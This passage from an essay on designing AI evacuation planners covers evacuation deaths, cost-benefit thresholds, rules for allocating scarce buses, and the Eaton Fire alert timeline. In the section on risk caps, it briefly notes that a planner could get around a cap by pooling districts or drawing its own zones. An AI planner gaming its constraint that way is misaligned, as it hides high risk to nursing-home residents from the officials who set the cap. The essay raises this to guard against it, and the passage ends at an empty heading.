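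All five homes were in the zone where the government had advised people to stay indoors. They evacuated because staff feared radiation and because food, gasoline and medicine were running out. To prevent these deaths, a planner would have had to send supplies and nurses as well as leave the homes out of its evacuation orders.

Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group of residents who stayed, so they could not separate the effect of the move from that of the earthquake and the shortages. *A Comparative Survival Analysis Between Evacuees and Nonevacuees Among Dialysis Patients* (2019) included patients who stayed. It followed 554 patients from a group of hospitals around Iwaki, about 50 km from the plant, until March 2017. The 418 who were evacuated had a hazard ratio for death of 1.17 compared with those who stayed, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.77 to 1.74.

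The study found no significant rise in deaths among evacuees, but the interval runs from about a quarter fewer deaths to three quarters more. Six years of follow-up could also dilute a burst of deaths in the first few weeks, when deaths in the nursing homes were highest. The patients were also younger, at 71 on average, while most of the nursing-home residents were over 80. I don't think the two studies contradict each other. Moving people who can travel, with planning, seems to add little risk, but rushing very frail people into unprepared buildings can more than double their death rate.

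Sheltering in place can also be deadly. Shimada, Nomura and colleagues (2018), in *Balancing the risk of the evacuation and sheltering-in-place options*, studied a hospital 22 km south of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant that moved some patients and kept others. Among the internal-medicine patients who stayed, the death rate was 1.57 times the rate before the accident (1.11 to 2.18), and most of the deaths came in the first 100 days. Those who left died at about half the earlier rate. This doesn't show that evacuating helped them, because the researchers knew how ill the patients had been on admission but not on the day of the move, and staff may have kept back the people least able to travel.

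Whether the nursing homes should have waited depends on the radiation their residents would have received. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident* compares the evacuation and radiation risks in days of life expectancy lost, for 191 residents and 184 staff of three homes. The residents lost about 11,000 days in total, or 58 each, from the rushed evacuation in March. If they had stayed until an orderly departure in June, residents and staff together would have lost about 27 days from radiation. They would have lost 1,100 days at a dose of 20 millisieverts each, and 5,800 days at 100 millisieverts. Even at the highest dose, the rushed move did more harm. But the comparison assumes that the homes could have kept running, which their managers had good reason to doubt.

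### What an evacuation costs in money

Most evacuees return home unhurt but lose money by leaving. To weigh their costs against deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which puts a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $112 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $11.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life would be $11.2 million. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, not to decisions about how much to spend on rescuing one particular person.

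In *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024) used that $11.2 million figure to put evacuation costs in context. They used location data from about 32.5 million smartphones a month nationwide to count trips during the 2018 to 2023 hurricane seasons from each coastal neighborhood between Texas and North Carolina to counties up to 500 miles away. They priced each trip by gasoline, wear on the car and the driver's time.

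Gellman and colleagues infer the cost from how people travel. People make fewer trips to places that cost more to reach, and the rate at which trips fall off shows how much a dollar matters to them (a coefficient of 0.0062 per dollar). When a hurricane hits their neighborhood, they become more likely to travel out of it (a coefficient of 0.0424). Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives about $7, the amount an average adult acts as if willing to pay to get away. Under a mandatory order, it is about $11. The researchers multiplied these amounts by the number of adults affected and got totals of between $11 million and just over $120 million a storm.

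| Hurricane | Evacuation cost | Deaths | Cost as a share of the value of lives lost | Deaths the evacuation had to prevent to cover its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian (2022) | $120.3 million | 152 | 7% | about 11 |
| Nicole (2022) | $97.3 million | 5 | 174% | about 9 |
| Idalia (2023) | $73.7 million | 5 | 132% | about 7 |
| Ida (2021) | $22.9 million | 96 | 2% | about 2 |
| Sally (2020) | $11.4 million | 5 | 20% | about 1 |

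The last column divides each cost by $11.2 million; the rest are the study's own figures.

Across all twelve storms in the study, evacuation cost about a tenth of the value of the lives lost. That figure pools all the costs and deaths, so Ian and Ida, which killed the most people, dominate it. For the median storm, the share was nearly a fifth.

Gellman and colleagues stress that neither figure can show whether an order was worth giving, because the table counts only deaths that occurred despite the evacuations. An evacuation that saved everybody would look infinitely expensive by this measure. The last column is more useful. Nicole's evacuation, which looks wasteful next to five deaths, was worth its cost if it prevented about nine others, but nobody knows whether it did.

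The cost estimates are also too low because they leave out hotels, meals and lost wages. They rest on how strongly people want to get away, which measures the cost of leaving only indirectly. The model also values an hour of driving by local household income. The study applies one average cost per adult to everyone, but a planner that used the underlying values zone by zone would calculate a lower cost for evacuating a poor neighborhood than a rich one.

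### Do most orders fail the test?

Losses after an evacuation trip may be much larger than those during it. *Should We Flee?* (Kaplan, 2026) finds that counties under evacuation orders had fewer deaths than similarly affected counties without them, but also lower personal income, fewer jobs and fewer businesses into the second year after the storm. Kaplan writes that these economic losses probably occurred because residents of wealthier neighborhoods were slow to return.

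Simply comparing counties with and without evacuation orders would mislead, because officials order evacuations in the places they expect the storm to hit hardest, and those places would lose more lives and income anyway. Kaplan uses an instrumental variable, which changes a county's chance of getting an order but affects its deaths and income only through that order. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast error put one of two equally battered counties on the storm's predicted track, and only that county received an order. Any later difference between the two would then be due to the order.

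An instrument fails if it affects the outcome other than through the evacuation order. In the illustration, the mistaken forecast would also have led shops to close and people to leave without an order, and the comparison would attribute the effects of both to the order. Even a sound instrument measures only the effects of orders that officials might or might not have issued. It provides little evidence about the most exposed stretches of coast, where any official would have ordered an evacuation and where an order probably saves the most lives.

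Kaplan then sets a threshold that weighs the deaths an order prevents against its lasting economic cost, and applies it to orders issued from 2016 to 2022. About a quarter of the orders pass, though 64 percent would if only mortality counted. The largest orders pass by a wide margin.

A made-up county shows why the result changes so much. Suppose an order covers 200,000 people and prevents four deaths, worth $44.8 million at $11.2 million each. Travel costs $11 per person, or $2.2 million in total, so the benefit far exceeds the cost. But if the order also lowers the county's income by $300 per resident over the next two years, the loss is $60 million and the order does more harm than good. Because $300 is less than half a percent of one year's income for an average American, a statistical estimate has to be very precise to tell that loss from no loss.

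The share of orders that pass also gives small and huge orders equal weight. If the benefits of the largest orders far exceed their costs, evacuation could be well worth it overall even though three in four orders fail.

County figures also miss a lot. Evacuation orders usually cover zones within a county, so a county average mixes people who were ordered to leave with neighbors who were not. A county's total deaths could fall while deaths in its nursing homes rise. When a resident moves away, the county loses that person's income even if they earn as much elsewhere.

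In *The Economic Impact of Hurricane Katrina on its Victims*, Deryugina, Kawano and Levitt (2018) used tax returns to follow people hit by the storm. Katrina had large and lasting effects on where its victims lived, but only small and temporary effects on their income and employment. Within a few years they were earning more than similar people in cities the storm had missed. Katrina destroyed over 200,000 homes, so a lasting effect on incomes would be more likely after it than after other hurricanes.

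Displacement may even have lengthened some lives. *Does When You Die Depend on Where You Live?*, by Tatyana Deryugina and David Molitor, found that Katrina raised the eight-year survival of elderly and disabled New Orleans residents by 2.07 percentage points, mostly because people moved to places with lower death rates. Kaestner (2020), in *Did Hurricane Katrina Reduce Mortality?*, disputes that the study's design can identify the effect on the people who moved. Even if disputed, the result, together with the Fukushima findings, is a reason not to assume that displacement does the same harm to everyone.

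A planner should give lost income some weight against deaths, because otherwise it will empty a city to remove a tiny risk. The people who lose the most from such an evacuation may be hourly workers with no savings. Governments already make this trade when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. Someone could object that a government can make up lost wages later and can't bring anyone back, but the stronger objections are about how to count lost income.

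The test should exclude income that only moves from one county to another, because it isn't a loss to the people concerned. If slow returns cause the losses, officials may be able to shrink them by reopening neighborhoods sooner, and a test that counts the whole loss against the order would lead them to cancel evacuations because of a problem that arises afterwards. The $11.2 million figure also doesn't hold at high risk. People who would accept $112 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying would not accept $560,000 for a 1 in 20 chance, which is the risk in zone A of the earlier flood example. Lost income should not affect the decision where danger is that high, but it should count in the outlying zones, where the order prevents few deaths and disrupts many lives.

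### What to add to the objective function

A more complete goal would be to minimize J = H + M + S + C/V. H is expected deaths from the hazard, and M is deaths caused by moving people, including deaths months later. S is deaths from failures of power, staffing or supplies among people who stay. C is the money people lose, and dividing it by V, the value of a statistical life, converts it into an equivalent number of deaths.

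Suppose a nursing home has 100 residents and a 1 in 10 chance of a flood that would kill 30 of them. If they stay, the expected number of flood deaths, H, is 3. A planner that counts only H would move them. At the Minamisoma rate, a rushed move would kill about 14, so a planner that also counts deaths from the move, M, would keep them where they are or look for a better way to move them. If the home is about to lose its generator and night staff, and 15 residents would die as a result, the expected deaths from staying rise to 18 and even the rushed move is better. The planner needs to know how many people would die from the hazard, from the move, and from losing power and staff, but for most nursing homes nobody has estimated the last two.

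For the general population, we can estimate M crudely from Rita. If 3.7 million people each spent 20 hours on the road and 100 died, there was one death for every 740,000 person-hours. In the flood example, clearing zone A first causes 10,000 vehicle-hours of queuing, or 20,000 person-hours, which implies 0.03 deaths. Sending both zones out together left about 27 people to die in the water. Road deaths therefore hardly matter when evacuating people in the path of the flood, but they add up when a planner moves millions of people outside it. The rate would be higher for the old and the sick, and in hot weather.

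At $11.2 million each, Rita's 100 evacuation deaths amount to a loss of about $1.1 billion, roughly nine times the travel cost of the most expensive evacuation that Gellman and colleagues studied. If designers have time to add only one term to the objective function, it should be M. Injuries are a lower priority. *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (Calvo, 2026), which models the cost of forecast errors, puts the average economic cost of an injury at $133,066, so about 84 injuries would equal one death. This comparison somewhat understates the harm of injuries, because economic cost excludes what people would pay to avoid pain.

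The period over which designers count deaths can matter as much as the terms of the objective. A planner scored on the day the roads clear would miss almost all of the Fukushima deaths, as well as the distress that follows a long displacement. Yasumura reports that in 2021, ten years after the accident, 6.1 percent of survey respondents from the evacuated municipalities had severe psychological distress, compared with 3.0 percent of the Japanese public. But the longer the period, the harder it is to tell which deaths the evacuation caused. Nomura and colleagues followed most of the nursing homes for about nine months and found far more deaths than usual. A planner that moves frail people should be scored over at least that long.

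## Who should be moved first when not everyone can be?

A planner that minimizes total expected deaths gives a death in one neighborhood the same weight as a death in another. When buses, crews or time are short, it sends buses and crews where they will save the most lives per hour. People who are slow or difficult to move therefore tend to come last, even when they are in the most danger.

People without cars need a bus that makes round trips. Nursing-home residents need ambulances and nurses, and the move itself kills some of them. People who miss phone alerts, because they are asleep or deaf or don't have a cell phone, need somebody to knock on the door, and a deputy doing that can't direct traffic. Kim, Kutanoglu and Hasenbein, in *Stochastic Optimization of Large-Scale Patient Evacuation Before Hurricanes*, allow six minutes to load each hospital patient, so an ambulance bus with 20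 patients takes two hours to fill. In that time, a city bus could probably carry out several loads of people who can walk.

### One fleet of buses, two districts

Suppose the buses can reach only one of two districts before a flood. One has apartments with 400 people, each with a 2 percent risk of death if left behind and none if moved. The other has nursing homes with 150 residents, each with a 6 percent risk if left behind and 3 percent if moved, because the journey is dangerous for them.

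| Plan | Expected deaths, apartments | Expected deaths, nursing homes | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buses | 8 | 9 | 17 | 6% |
| Buses to the apartments | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6% |
| Buses to the nursing homes | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 3% |

Going to the apartments saves 8 expected lives and going to the nursing homes saves 4.5, but only going to the nursing homes lowers the highest individual risk, so the right choice depends on the rule. Here n is the number of people in a group and r is the risk each of them faces under a given plan.

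- Minimize total expected deaths: choose the plan with the smallest sum of n × r over all groups. The buses go to the apartments.
- Minimize the highest individual risk: choose the plan whose largest r is smallest. The buses go to the nursing homes.
- Minimize deaths subject to a cap: discard every plan that leaves any group with a risk above a limit c, then choose the one with the fewest expected deaths.

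If c is 6 percent or more, both trips meet the cap and the buses go to the apartments. If c is at least 3 percent but less than 6, only the trip to the nursing homes meets it, so the buses go there. If c is below 3 percent, neither trip does, and the planner needs a fallback, such as asking an official for more buses.

### The case for each rule

If the 550 people had to choose a rule before learning which district they would live in, they would have good reason to minimize total deaths. Their average risk of death would be 1.6 percent with the buses at the apartments and 2.3 percent with the buses at the nursing homes. The rule also counts every life equally, which is easy to explain. But people do know where they live, and a planner that leaves a neighborhood until last in one storm will probably do so in the next, because road layouts and car ownership change slowly.

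Minimizing the highest risk puts the person in most danger first, as a hospital emergency room does. But it ignores how many lives each move is expected to save. If moving the nursing-home residents lowered their risk only from 6 percent to 5.9, the rule would still send the buses there, saving 0.15 expected lives instead of 8. Medicine also has a precedent against it, since responders to a mass-casualty disaster may pass over patients they are unlikely to save. The rule is also sensitive to bad data, because among hundreds of small groups, the highest risk estimate is often an overestimate.

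With a cap on risk, the planner minimizes expected deaths unless that would leave some group's risk intolerably high. The cap causes no extra deaths when there are enough buses for everyone. Here, a 5 percent cap raises expected deaths by 3.5, and an official who accepts that increase is treating one death prevented in the nursing homes as worth at least 1.8 in the apartments. Some people would reject that weighting, especially since nursing-home residents have fewer years left on average. Counting years of life instead of lives would favor the apartments even more strongly, but it would rank people by age.

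A planner can also get around the cap by pooling the two districts into one group. With the buses at the apartments, the average risk is then 1.6 percent, which passes a cap of 2 percent even though the nursing-home residents still face a 6 percent risk. Letting a planner draw its own zones creates the same loophole. A cap is probably the best default of the three, provided that officials set the groups and the limit before an emergency and the planner reports how many additional deaths to expect under the cap.

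The choice between two bad plans may also be avoidable. Suppose a van with a generator, medicine and night nurses could reach the nursing homes while the buses went to the apartments, and that this cut the residents' risk from 6 percent to 4. Expected deaths would fall to 6, fewer than under either bus plan, and the residents' risk would be under a 5 percent cap. Under any of the three rules, the planner can choose this plan only if its designers have let it send supplies and staff as well as buses.

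### What the Hurricane Harvey models optimized

When Hurricane Harvey flooded southeast Texas in August 2017, SETRAC, a regional medical council, moved more than 1,500 patients out of 44 facilities. In *A stochastic optimization model for patient evacuation from health care facilities*, Kim, Toplu-Tutay and colleagues (2024) used the storm to test a program that plans such evacuations.

About 48 hours before landfall, the program chooses staging areas, where ambulances and ambulance buses wait, and how many vehicles to put at each. It then routes those vehicles in each of 25 scenarios, which the researchers built by sampling landfall points from the official forecast and simulating the floods that would follow. It looks for the staging plan with the lowest expected cost across the scenarios. The number of patients to move ranged from 1,239 to 6,722, depending on where the storm came ashore.

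The best plan used two staging areas, one in Houston and one in Beaumont. It cost $4.08 million and took an average of 1.56 hours to evacuate each patient. In the model, using only the Houston stadium that served as a staging area during Harvey cost $4.74 million and took an average of 2.65 hours. The figures for the stadium are simulated because the researchers could not get enough data on the real operation to compare it with their plans. Letting nursing-home residents go to hospitals as well as other nursing homes cut the cost of the two-site plan by another 4 percent and the average time to 1.51 hours.

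The model is little help in deciding who should go first, because it assumes an unlimited supply of ambulances and requires every flooded facility to evacuate fully. Each vehicle makes one trip, so the 16 ambulance buses Texas had, which hold 20 patients each, could carry 320 people. In the worst scenario, the other 6,402 patients would each need their own ambulance, and no regional agency is likely to find that many in two days. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on vehicles could leave some patients behind and would raise the question of who goes first.

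If a limit on ambulances were added but the planner still minimized cost, it would tend to leave behind patients in remote places, because the cost of a trip depends mostly on distance. If it were allowed to leave anyone behind, the cheapest plan would be to move nobody.

In the model, who moves at all depends on the flood depth at which a facility must evacuate. An average of 3,823 people have to move if any predicted flooding triggers an evacuation, compared with 1,127 if the trigger is four feet of water. Kim and colleagues present the difference mainly as a saving in money, but the higher trigger would also spare about 2,700 frail people a dangerous journey while leaving them in buildings that might take on several feet of water. The model doesn't count deaths from either evacuating or staying, so an official can't use it to choose between the two depths. The researchers leave out the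 harm of needless evacuation because they assume that failing to evacuate is far worse. The deaths among evacuated nursing-home residents in Fukushima are a reason to doubt that assumption when only a few inches of water are expected.

Lead time matters more for patients than for people who can drive. In the earlier hospital-only model by Kim and colleagues, in the most expensive of three storm cases, 16 ambulance buses cut the expected cost by 34 percent when crews had eight hours to work. With four hours, the reduction fell to 9 percent, because loading a single bus could take two of those hours.

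Other researchers have chosen goals closer to what a planner would need. Kim and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Bish, Agca and Glick for evacuating a single hospital, which minimizes the risk from the hazard plus the risk from transport and takes account of how ill each patient is. Another model, by Rabbani and colleagues, covers several facilities and allows for the possibility that not everyone can be moved, minimizing both the evacuation time and the number of patients left behind.

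### People missing from the data

All three rules depend on knowing who is in each group. Jason Fallon warned that a model might not know which residents have no vehicles. "It only knows what we can provide to it," he told Falconer in September 2026.

Suppose the buses can go either to the apartments from the earlier example, where they save 8 expected lives, or to a neighborhood where 200 people without cars each have a 5 percent risk of dying if left and none if moved. Moving all 200 would save 10 expected lives, but if only 60 of them appear in the planner's records, it calculates a saving of 3 and sends the buses to the apartments. A planner that minimized the highest risk would correctly choose the neighborhood, because it ignores group size, but it might send too few buses. If none of the 200 were in the records, all three rules would fail.

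Before Hurricane Rita, local emergency planners did not know about many older Texans who lived on their own, according to The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations*, and responders did not always know which care facilities were in their area. Texas has since created a registry that local officials can sort and download before a storm. Nursing homes and assisted-living centers must register, but individuals choose whether to. A Houston official told the Tribune that some people with disabilities stay off such lists because they fear that disclosing a disability will make them targets. The city turned to groups that residents already dealt with, such as Meals on Wheels, to sign people up.

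A planner can partly work around an incomplete registry by using census surveys, which estimate how many households in an area have no car but don't identify them. Those estimates are good enough for deciding which district to send buses to, and the registry can then supply the addresses it has. Treating the registry as a full count would repeat the error in the example.

Being on an evacuation list doesn't help people who are put in the wrong category. During Hurricane Rita, Texas health officials sorted evacuees on a scale from 0 to 5, and some people were sent to the wrong shelter and had to be moved again. The state now uses two categories, medical and general. An AI planner could handle hundreds of categories, but somebody still has to put each person in the right one, often in a hurry.

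Many places lack even a plan for using such data. Piedmont Exedra described a December 2019 state audit of Ventura, Sonoma and Butte counties, all of which had recently had some of California's worst wildfires. The audit found that none had complete, up-to-date plans for alerting, evacuating and sheltering residents, including those who were old or disabled or who spoke little English.

### The dispute over Altadena

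The Eaton Fire of January 2025 killed 19 people in and around Altadena, a community of nearly 43,000 that Los Angeles County governs directly. All but one lived in West Altadena, a historically Black area, and their average age was 77 (KFI AM 640, *AG Opens Civil Rights Probe into Eaton Fire Response in West Altadena*, 2026). Evacuation alerts reportedly reached West Altadena several hours later than the rest of the community (Spoto, *Climate Justice Moves to States With California's Fire Probe*, 2026).

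The county fire department commissioned a consulting firm, Citygate Associates, to investigate. According to the department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), the firm's May 2026 report found no evidence of bias in the evacuation decisions and no delay by the commanders. It concluded that commanders had given appropriate priority to older and disabled people, and that they lacked a live picture of the fire because high winds had grounded aircraft.

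Survivors' groups rejected the report. HeySoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* reports that one group said the consultants had relied heavily on the records and recollections of fire department insiders. Joy Chen, who leads a survivors' network, said her alert came well over two hours after the order the department cites. Her account and the department's can both be accurate, since the order covered only part of West Altadena and other zones received theirs later.

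California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a civil-rights investigation in February 2026 into whether the county's response harmed people of a particular race, age or disability status more than others (a disparate impact), according to Bloomberg Government's *LA County's Eaton Fire Response to Be Investigated by Bonta* (2026). Citygate answered a different question. Commanders can apply the same standard to every neighborhood and still warn one much later, for instance because they know less about what is happening there, so a finding of no bias in their decisions would not settle Bonta's case.

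The newest evidence is a state audit released on December 1, 2026. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reported that all 19 deaths in the Eaton Fire occurred in the nine groups of zones that got phone alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. The auditors did not establish that late alerts caused any deaths. The fire may have moved fastest in those zones, which would explain both the late alerts and the deaths. The auditors recommended more targeted help and information for people with disabilities and similar needs.

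Evidence on how the county treated Altadena before the fire is thinner. In a survey of 1,228 residents, about three in four households said they had received no fire-preparedness outreach from the county in the previous year, according to an opinion article by Aimery Thomas, a survivor whose firm ran the survey (CalMatters' *Did Altadena’s unincorporated status play a role in safety lapses* (2026)). That would be evidence of unequal treatment only if households elsewhere in the county had received more.

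Bonta's investigation was still under way in May, and his office does not appear to have announced any findings by early December 2026. Its outcome could matter for AI planners, because a planner can have a disparate impact without any data on race. For example, a planner that located fires using cameras and emergency calls would tend to order evacuations later in neighborhoods with fewer cameras. Designers could check for such gaps by comparing lead times across neighborhoods and age groups in simulated fires. These gaps may be illegal in some states but not others. Bonta is relying on California law, while the Trump administration has told the US Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement.

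## When should the order be given if the forecast may be wrong?

The dispute over Altadena is partly about how sure commanders should have been before they told people to leave. Officials face this question in every evacuation, because they usually run out of time if they wait for certainty. The simplest rule is to order an evacuation when the probability of a strike is greater than the cost of evacuating divided by the loss that evacuating would prevent.

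### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability that the hazard strikes the zone, and let C be the cost of evacuating, which people bear whether or not the hazard strikes. Let L be the loss that evacuation prevents if the hazard strikes, and let R be the loss that a strike causes even after an order, for example because some people stay.

| | Hazard strikes | Hazard misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order | C + R | C |
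| No order | L + R | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the disaster strikes, C the loss caused by evacuating, L the loss an order would prevent if the disaster strikes, and R the loss it can't prevent. The expected loss is C + pR with an order and p(L + R) without one. The order is better when C + pR < p(L + R), which simplifies to p > C/L. R cancels out, so deaths that an order can't prevent don't affect the decision.

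Suppose an order would cover 100,000 people and cause one death in transit, so C is 1. If the storm strikes, 50 people would die without the order and 5 with it, so L is 45. The threshold is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Suppose travel, hotels and lost pay also cost $30 million. At $10 million a life, that equals three more deaths, so C rises to 4 and the threshold to 4/45, or 8.9 percent.

An official who gives orders at exactly that probability will be wrong about ten times in eleven. The orders are still worth giving, because eleven of them cause losses equivalent to 44 deaths, and the one that comes before a strike prevents 45. Orders given at higher probabilities are false alarms less often.

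The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. Hurricane Rita's evacuation killed roughly 2.7 people for every 100,000 who left. At that rate, with the same $30 million, the threshold would be 12.7 percent. If the only money cost were travel, which Gellman and colleagues estimated at about $11 per adult for mandatory orders, and transit killed one person, the threshold would be 2.5 percent. If false alarms also make people less willing to leave next time, C is higher than any of these estimates. If only half the people comply, the transit deaths and the lives saved both fall by about half, so the threshold stays where it was.

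The threshold should also differ from zone to zone. In an inland zone of the same size, where an evacuation would save only 6 people in a strike, the threshold would be 4/6, or 67 percent. Forecasters can rarely be that sure while there is still time to leave. A planner that applied one threshold to the whole county would either leave the coast in danger or evacuate the inland suburbs unnecessarily.

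The planner needs a probability, which a single best forecast doesn't provide. Suppose a storm's predicted track passes 100 miles from a city, and the city floods if the actual track comes within 50 miles. If track errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 miles, the chance of a flood is about 2 percent. If the standard deviation is 50 miles, the chance is about 16 percent. The predicted track is the same in both cases, but only the less certain forecast justifies an order at a threshold of 8.9 percent. Kim and Bickel (2008) criticized an earlier evacuation model because its "risk index" mostly reflected the average forecast intensity and contained little information about uncertainty.

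The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that the hazard strikes about 9 percent of the places given a 9 percent chance. Calibration is hard to check because a county may face a serious storm only every few years, and even 100 such forecasts could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 14 strikes by chance. Designers would have to pool records from many places or rely on simulated storms.

### The value of waiting

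The cost-loss rule assumes the official has only one chance to decide. In practice, the official can wait for the next forecast, which will probably be better.

Suppose the chance of a strike is now 10 percent, just above the 8.9 percent threshold. In twelve hours, a new forecast will put it at either 40 percent or 2.5 percent. The first outcome has a 1 in 5 chance and the second a 4 in 5 chance, which average out to today's 10 percent. In the same units as before, counting only the losses that an order could affect:

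- Ordering now costs 4.
- Never ordering costs 0.1 × 45 = 4.5.
- Waiting, then ordering only if the chance rises to 40 percent, costs 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (0.025 × 45) = 1.7.

Waiting is clearly best if a late order works as well as an early one, even though the probability is already above the threshold. If an order twelve hours later would save only 30 of the 45 people, the expected loss from waiting rises to 2.9. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the late order would fail to save about 29 of the 45. A very late order can be worse than none, because water or fire may catch people in their cars who would have been safer indoors.

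Waiting therefore adds little risk while lead time is well above clearance time, but the risk rises quickly as the two get closer. US Army Corps of Engineers studies have put Miami's clearance time at 20 to 30 hours, depending on the storm. If a hurricane is due in 60 hours but could plausibly arrive 18 hours early, officials who plan for a 30-hour clearance can wait 12 hours, long enough to receive two more official forecasts. A planner that used the expected arrival time would allow a 30-hour wait, which would be dangerous in a storm like Isaias that arrives earlier than several models predict.

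Shortening clearance time lets officials decide later, with a better forecast. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) concludes that, for tropical storms, needing less lead time can substantially reduce the expected total of preparation costs and storm damage. Extra buses or an earlier opening of highway shoulders therefore help even in storms that miss, because officials who know they can clear a zone quickly can wait and may never have to give the order.

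While the forecast develops, officials can open shelters, call in bus drivers or issue an evacuation warning before deciding whether to order an evacuation. Each step has its own C and L, and because C is small, each is justified at a lower probability than an order. A planner could also decide in advance what to do under each forecast that might come next.

### How many false alarms hurricane officials have to accept

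*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) relates lead time to uncertainty about a hurricane's track, and then to the errors that officials should expect. Regnier used the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes to build a Markov model, in which the chance of each next movement depends only on the storm's present state. Running the model many times from one position shows how often a storm there goes on to strike a given city, and how soon.

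With typical clearance times, if officials want at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76 percent of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places, over 90 percent will be.

For every ten hurricanes that strike a city, these officials evacuate in time for nine. If 76 percent of their orders are false alarms, they give about 38 orders to catch those nine storms, and if 90 percent are, they give 90. With the invented figures above, 38 orders do as much harm as 152 deaths and prevent 405, so the policy is a good one. Ninety orders do as much harm as 360 deaths and prevent the same 405, which is barely worth it. In the inland zone, where each timely order saves only 6 people, the nine correct orders would prevent 54 deaths, so the policy would do far more harm than good at either false alarm rate. A fixed limit on missed evacuations is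 therefore a poor goal for a planner that covers many places.

Regnier also found that if big coastal cities could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72, evacuation costs would fall by hundreds of millions of dollars in an average year, though the savings varied considerably along the coast.

Forecasts have improved since 2008, but nobody appears to have recalculated the 76 percent. The closest evidence is *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2023), which found that errors in wind-speed forecasts fell by nearly 50 percent between 2007 and 2020. Using data on 18 major US hurricanes, it estimated that these improvements cut the total cost of a hurricane by 18 percent, or about $5 billion for an average storm in the data. That total covers federal spending on protection before landfall, damage (including deaths), and federal recovery spending. It doesn't include what evacuees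 spend, and the paper doesn't study track forecasts separately.

If 76 percent of orders are false alarms, as in Regnier's figure, officials give 3.2 false alarms for every correct order. As a crude estimate, if that ratio fell in proportion to the forecast error, halving the error would reduce it to 1.6, and 61 percent of orders would still be false alarms. A place that started at 90 percent would end up at 82 percent. Longer clearance times in growing coastal cities could cancel part of the gain.

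Researchers could get a better answer by simulation. Lowe, Young and Evans (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Hurricane Evacuation Costs in Florida*, describe a program that calculates evacuation costs for different track errors and lead times. They generated more than 83,000 artificial hurricanes based on storms that had struck Florida. Running the same kind of program with the errors of a current AI forecasting model would show how many false alarms a planner using that model should expect.

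### Wildfires and trigger lines

Officials have days to watch the odds change before a hurricane, but only hours in a wildfire or, as in Lytton, minutes. Wildfires leave little time to estimate and debate probabilities, so fire agencies can make much of the decision in advance by drawing trigger lines.

A trigger line is drawn on the map around a zone, often along a ridge, road or creek that crews can recognize. When the fire reaches the line, officials order the zone to evacuate. People need time to get out before the fire arrives, so the line's minimum distance from the zone is the fire's speed multiplied by the time needed to decide, send the alert and clear the zone. If deciding and alerting take half an hour and clearing takes an hour and a half, the line should be at least 2 miles out for a fire moving at 1 mph and at least 6 miles out for one moving at 3 mph.

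Fire moves faster downwind and uphill, so the line is usually much farther from the zone on the upwind side than on the others. The line also has to change with the weather, because one drawn for a calm day would be too close in a windstorm, and one drawn for the worst wind would cause many false alarms in ordinary weather. Planners can draw several lines for different wind speeds, and an AI planner connected to a fire simulator could redraw them as the wind changed.

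The cost-loss rule still applies, but planners use it when they draw the line. Many fires that reach a line will never reach the zone, because the wind drops or crews stop them. Moving the line farther out gives people more time to leave but causes more false alarms. Planners can settle that trade-off months before a fire, so commanders then only have to know whether the fire has reached the line.

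In a windstorm, it can be hard to tell when a fire has reached the line that triggers the evacuation order. Embers can fly over the line and start new fires behind it, and smoke, darkness or grounded aircraft can keep planners from seeing the fire front. A fire may also start inside the line, which leaves too little time for everyone to get out. The planner then has to compare the danger on the roads with the danger in a refuge, such as a large parking lot.

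### The night of the Eaton Fire

All of these problems came up in Altadena on January 7 and 8, 2025. The fire started at 6:18 p.m. and first spread east. The wind had grounded every aircraft by 6:45. The county ordered many communities near the origin to leave, including eastern Altadena, but not the neighborhoods west of Lake Avenue, a north-south street that separated evacuation zones.

The timeline below draws on three accounts. McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, reviewed the alerts, and Los Angeles County published excerpts from the firm's account of the night. *Southern California Fires Timeline Report Released* (2025) describes a timeline that the Fire Safety Research Institute, a nonprofit, compiled for the state from radio recordings, dispatch records, images and conversations with residents. A newspaper story on that timeline, carried by Magzter, gives the early signs of westward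 spread. The time the main front crossed Lake Avenue comes from the Los Angeles County Fire Department.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:26 p.m. | County sends the first evacuation orders |
| 9:30 p.m. | Spot fires are burning west of the fire's origin |
| 10:22 p.m. | First of several radio calls reporting spread west toward Lake Avenue |
| 10:50 p.m. | First reports of fire west of Lake Avenue |
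| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed burning building west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Field crew reports by radio that the front seems to be moving west along the foothills |
| 3:25 a.m. | County sends the first alerts to areas west of Lake Avenue |
| About 5:13 a.m. | Main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

The area west of Lake Avenue, where all but one of the 19 deaths occurred, received no warning before the evacuation order, according to the newspaper summary in the Fire Safety Research Institute's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025).

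### Was the order late?

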